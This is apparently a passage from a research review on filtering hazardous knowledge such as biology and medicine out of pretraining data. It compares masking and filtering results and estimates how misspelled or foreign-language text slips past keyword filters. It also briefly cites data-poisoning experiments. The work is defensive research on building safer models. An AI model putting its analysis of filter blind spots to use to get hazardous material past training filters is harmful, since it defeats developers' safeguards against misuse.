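Masking makes the model slightly worse at everything else. At a 1 percent miss rate, the masked model's English was about as good as that of the model trained on filtered text when that model was 80 percent of the way through training. In a second experiment, the team trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Masking reduced the model's general knowledge about as much as training with 5 percent less compute would have.

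| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Also remove related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The percentages measure how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, so a high percentage is good only for biology. Negative percentages mean the filtered models improved, because they spent more of their training on general subjects. Masking removed more biology than either filter and preserved more related science than the stricter one. After masking, it took retraining on about 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the biology, the same as after the stricter filter.

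However, the missed Spanish was a random sample of the same stories as the labelled Spanish, and a keyword filter's misses are not random. If all the labelled text were English papers on a subject, the model might not process an Arabic page on that subject with the same reserved weights. Gaber and colleagues found that models learn the same fact largely separately in English and Arabic, which suggests masking could work poorly on the Arabic page. Misspelled English shares more tokens with the labelled text than Arabic does, so masking might work better on it.

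### Filtering medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering in terms of computing power. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, with and without medical text. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally well:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

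For the largest models, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder caused one of over 7,000-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

The 7,000-fold figure is the less certain of the two. Under the scaling rule that Rathi and Radford followed, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so their smallest model used about 870 times less compute than their largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model they trained. The slowdown also doesn't mean the model has one seven-thousandth of the medical knowledge, since loss falls slowly as compute increases.

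Question-answering tests support the general result. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in other subjects changed little apart from a small drop in biology. When the models answered health questions in their own words, a language model judge rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering affected these answers less, probably because it left in medical sentences from documents about other subjects.

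To measure the effect of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their token classifier's labels, then trained models with up to 521 million weights. The classifier already disagreed with 11 percent of the automatically generated labels they used as a reference. Reversing a share r of its decisions changes the error rate to:

1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

Reversing 5 percent of filtering decisions raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but additional errors mattered less when the error rate was already high.

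The reversals removed harmless tokens as well as letting medical ones through, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of misses. They also affected tokens one at a time, so a model might see "catheter" in a sentence whose other medical words were hidden. A document that passes a keyword filter is complete, so the same number of missed tokens could teach a model more in a whole document than scattered through a corpus.

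A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. This also removes more of the harmless text, but Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn ordinary subjects from what is left. In their experiments, removing more tokens improved the balance between forgetting medicine and keeping other knowledge, given enough scale, although performance on other text still got worse.

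They ran this test with their best classifier, without the artificial errors, so it supports the claim about poor classifiers only indirectly. Lowering the threshold also helps only if the missed text scored fairly close to the old threshold. It might catch a medical page written in everyday language, but not a translated page that the classifier scores as completely harmless.

### Image generators trained without unsafe images

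*No Safe Dose* trained image generators with 1.2 billion weights on data containing different shares of unsafe images. It then tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to elicit unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 20.6% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% |
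| 5% | 8.2 million | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 26.4% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% |

Removing every image that the safety classifier flagged from the training data lowered the share of generated images that were unsafe only from 20.6 to 16.6 percent. A stricter filter, which removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, lowered it to 13.6 percent. With ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of generated images were unsafe, whatever the model had trained on.

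The share of unsafe training images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6 percent of the output was unsafe when the training collection held 7.9 million images, and 26.2 percent when it held 1 million. Training for twice as long on data with 0.6 percent unsafe images hardly changed the share of unsafe output, although the model saw each unsafe image more often.

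If the models built the remaining unsafe images from harmless elements, as the previous section suggested, the result is more relevant to abusive language than to hazardous facts. A language model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a supplier's name, by combining unrelated sentences.

### Whether larger models need better filters

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But Shilov, Cloud and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because larger models tend to learn more from each example and a few missed documents could be enough to teach them something dangerous. They also cite poisoning experiments in which the number of planted malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew.

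These views are compatible because they concern different quantities. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one, and that gap can widen even as the filtered models improve. In a made-up example, a small model answers 40 percent of questions on a subject correctly without filtering and 30 percent with it, while a large model answers 80 and 45 percent. Filtering lowers the small model's score by 10 points and the large model's by 35, but the large filtered model still knows more than the small one. In the experiments, medical loss fell as the filtered models grew, but more slowly than in the unfiltered ones. For someone trying to prevent misuse, the filtered model's knowledge matters more than the gap.

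Retraining gives some evidence that larger models need fewer examples. In *DETER*, a filtered model with 113 million weights needed about 130,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with 1.03 billion weights needed about 100,000, even though it had to match a stronger unfiltered model. With token filtering, the number rose with model size, from 160,000 to 230,000, but the researchers also filtered more heavily at the largest size. As noted in the previous section, the models may have been adapting mainly to the style of the papers, so these figures are weak evidence of how much text a model needs to learn an individual fact.

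Models can learn some facts from very few examples. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts over periods of 20,000 training steps and counted how many passages mentioned both the subject and the answer. Among facts with only 1 to 10 such passages in a period, the model newly learned about 8 percent. It also forgot roughly 5 percent of facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times, so frequent exposure doesn't guarantee that a model retains a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on common facts but differed considerably on rare ones. If a filter removes most documents about a fact, the fact becomes rare in the training data, so how much a model learns from the missed text could depend on which model is trained.

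Small models may also fail to learn something that larger ones would learn from the same corpus. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). A model with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30 percent of the text or less, but about 80 percent of the details when they made up 40 percent. Below the threshold, longer training hardly helped. A model with 70 million weights was trained on each biography about 3,000 times, with biographies at 20 percent of the text, and still recalled almost nothing.

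Gu and colleagues explain this by the limit on how much a model can store. A small model reduces its overall loss more by storing patterns in ordinary web text than by storing individual birth dates. A larger model has room for both, so its threshold is lower. An amount of missed text that seems harmless in an experiment on a small model could therefore teach a larger model a great deal.

The thresholds don't apply to a filter's misses, which make up far less than 10 percent of a corpus. The experiment's text also covered hundreds of thousands of people. When the researchers used fewer biographies but kept their total share the same, each biography appeared more often and the models memorised more of them. A few hazardous facts that recur in many missed documents could therefore be easier to learn than a larger number that each appear once.

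The size of the corpus also matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on them. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the same text less well when it was repeated the same number of times. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

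Adding data dilutes the text a filter misses only if the new data contains little target text. If a developer crawls ten times as many pages of the same kind, the corpus will contain about ten times as much target text, and a filter with the same recall will miss about ten times as much, so the missed text will make up about the same share of the corpus. Adding ten times as much computer code instead would dilute hazardous biology, because few programs contain any.

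The language experiments that varied filtering errors all used models with at most 521 million weights, so they can't settle the dispute. Rathi and Radford suggest the trend could be U-shaped, with filtering becoming more effective as models grow and then less effective once models can learn from a few missed samples. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion weights.

### Reworded test questions

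The experiments closest to a test of obfuscated text come from research on benchmarks. Developers try to remove test questions from training data so that a model can't learn the answers, usually by searching for matching strings. This search misses reworded questions, much as a blocklist misses misspelled text, and a model can still learn from them. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on reworded questions reached the level of GPT-4, then the leading model, on three common benchmarks.

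In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched 1 percent of its pretraining corpus and all of its later training data. For each test question, they used embeddings to find similar passages, then had a language model judge whether solving the passage's problem would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one match for 76 percent of the problems in one programming benchmark and for every problem in another.

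They then ran several published methods for removing test questions on these matches. No single method removed more than 6.5 percent of the matches. All the methods combined removed 10.9 percent for the first benchmark and 0.6 percent for the second. These figures may understate how well string matching works in general, because Olmo's developers had already tried to remove test questions and may have removed the copies that were easiest to detect.

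Spiesberger and colleagues also tested what a model learns from such text by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark, with worked answers. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, so the model had learned something about the type of question as well as individual answers. In a more realistic test, reworded questions made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real data. Accuracy on the half left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on passages that had similar embeddings but didn't match any question had almost no effect.

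This shows that a small share of text can pass a string search and still change a model's answers. But fine-tuning starts with a model that already has most of the knowledge and skill it needs, and worked answers teach it how to apply them. In pretraining, the model has to learn new facts from a missed page among billions of others. The reworded questions were also in clear, correctly spelled English, so the model didn't have to connect an altered name with the usual one.

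### An illustrative estimate

The earlier results on altered and foreign text allow a rough estimate of how much the kind of missed text could matter. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 target documents and a filter has 98 percent recall, so it misses 2,000. Multiplying the misses by their exposure equivalence gives the number of plain English documents that would have the same effect:

plain-document equivalent = target documents × (1 − recall) × exposure equivalence

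| If all 2,000 missed documents are | Exposure equivalence | Plain-document equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 1 | 2,000 |
| Lightly misspelled | 0.8 (assumed) | 1,600 |
| Heavily altered, with half the tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 | 260–380 |
| In a foreign language, model with 7 billion weights | 0.059 | 118 |
| In a foreign language, model with 360 million weights | 0.009 | 18 |

At the same 98 percent recall, the misspelled documents a filter missed would teach the model nearly 14 times as much as missed foreign ones would at 0.059. A filter that missed only foreign text could therefore miss about 27,000 documents, a recall of 73 percent, before the model learned as much as it would from the misspelled text missed at 98 percent recall.

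The 0.8 for misspelled text is an assumption based on the highest value that Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found for lightly altered passages in their study of memorisation. The figures for heavily altered text come from the same study. It measured memory for exact wording, so the true values for plain questions could be much lower.

The foreign-language figures come from Gaber and colleagues' work with English and Arabic and have wide margins of error. They apply only when the question and the document are in different languages, so a user who asks in Arabic about facts from 2,000 Arabic documents would benefit from all 2,000.

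The documents a filter misses would really be a mixture. If half of the 2,000 were in plain English, 30 percent were lightly misspelled and 20 percent were in a foreign language, they would be equivalent to 2,000 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.059), or about 1,500 plain documents. Two-thirds of that total would come from the plain English documents, so finding out why the filter missed them would help more than improving its handling of obfuscated text.

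The number of correct answers the model would gain also depends on how many facts the documents cover. Spread evenly over 100 facts, 1,600 plain documents would provide 16 exposures to each. In the smaller English and Arabic model, 1,000 English exposures to a fact raised accuracy by about 49 percentage points, so 16 would add less than 1 point if the effect were proportional. The real gain would probably be somewhat larger, since accuracy rose fastest at first. If the same documents covered only two facts, each would get 800 exposures, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 39 points. A much larger corpus would dilute these effects, while a larger model might learn more from each document.

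### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have followed obfuscated target text through the whole chain, from a keyword filter through pretraining to a model's answers to plain questions. Researchers could do this by combining methods that already exist. Gaber and colleagues' invented facts are a good starting point, because a model can't have learned them anywhere else. The researchers would write many documents about each fact and put them into one of several forms, as in these examples:

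| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks |
| Misspelled | Arqous is a spcie extracted from celrey stalks |
| Reformatted | Arqous: s p i c e, source: c e l e r y stalks |
| Code-switched | Arqous es una especia extracted from tallos de apio |

They would assign facts to forms at random and vary the number of documents per fact, as Wei and colleagues did with their inserted texts. Some facts would appear in no documents, to show how often a model guesses correctly. The blocklist would contain ordinary terms from the subject, such as "spice" and "celery", because a developer would not know the invented names in advance. The corpus would also need harmless documents that use the same terms, because otherwise the filter could achieve perfect recall by deleting everything about food.

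Next, the researchers run the filter and record which documents pass. This gives a miss rate for each form. If they add the documents before text extraction and quality filtering, they can also see how many of the altered documents those steps remove.

Researchers would then train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered one. They need the unfiltered model because the filter should remove most of the plain documents, leaving too few to measure how much a model learns from each one. For a third corpus, they could let a known number of plain documents bypass the filter, to test whether a few correctly spelled pages help a model understand many misspelled ones.

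After training, the researchers would ask every question in plain English, in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. They would repeat some questions with the altered spelling or in the other language. If a model could answer only the altered version, it would have learned the fact without connecting it to the usual words. For each form, the experiment would measure a miss rate and an exposure equivalence from the same corpus. These measurements could replace the assumed figures in the estimate above.

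Wei and colleagues chose model and corpus sizes that academic groups could afford. The inserted text made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and did not harm general performance, so an experiment of similar size could test thousands of invented facts in a single training run. To address the dispute over scale, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes while keeping the corpus and the number of missed documents fixed. They should then compare the filtered models' accuracy on the invented facts directly, as well as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.
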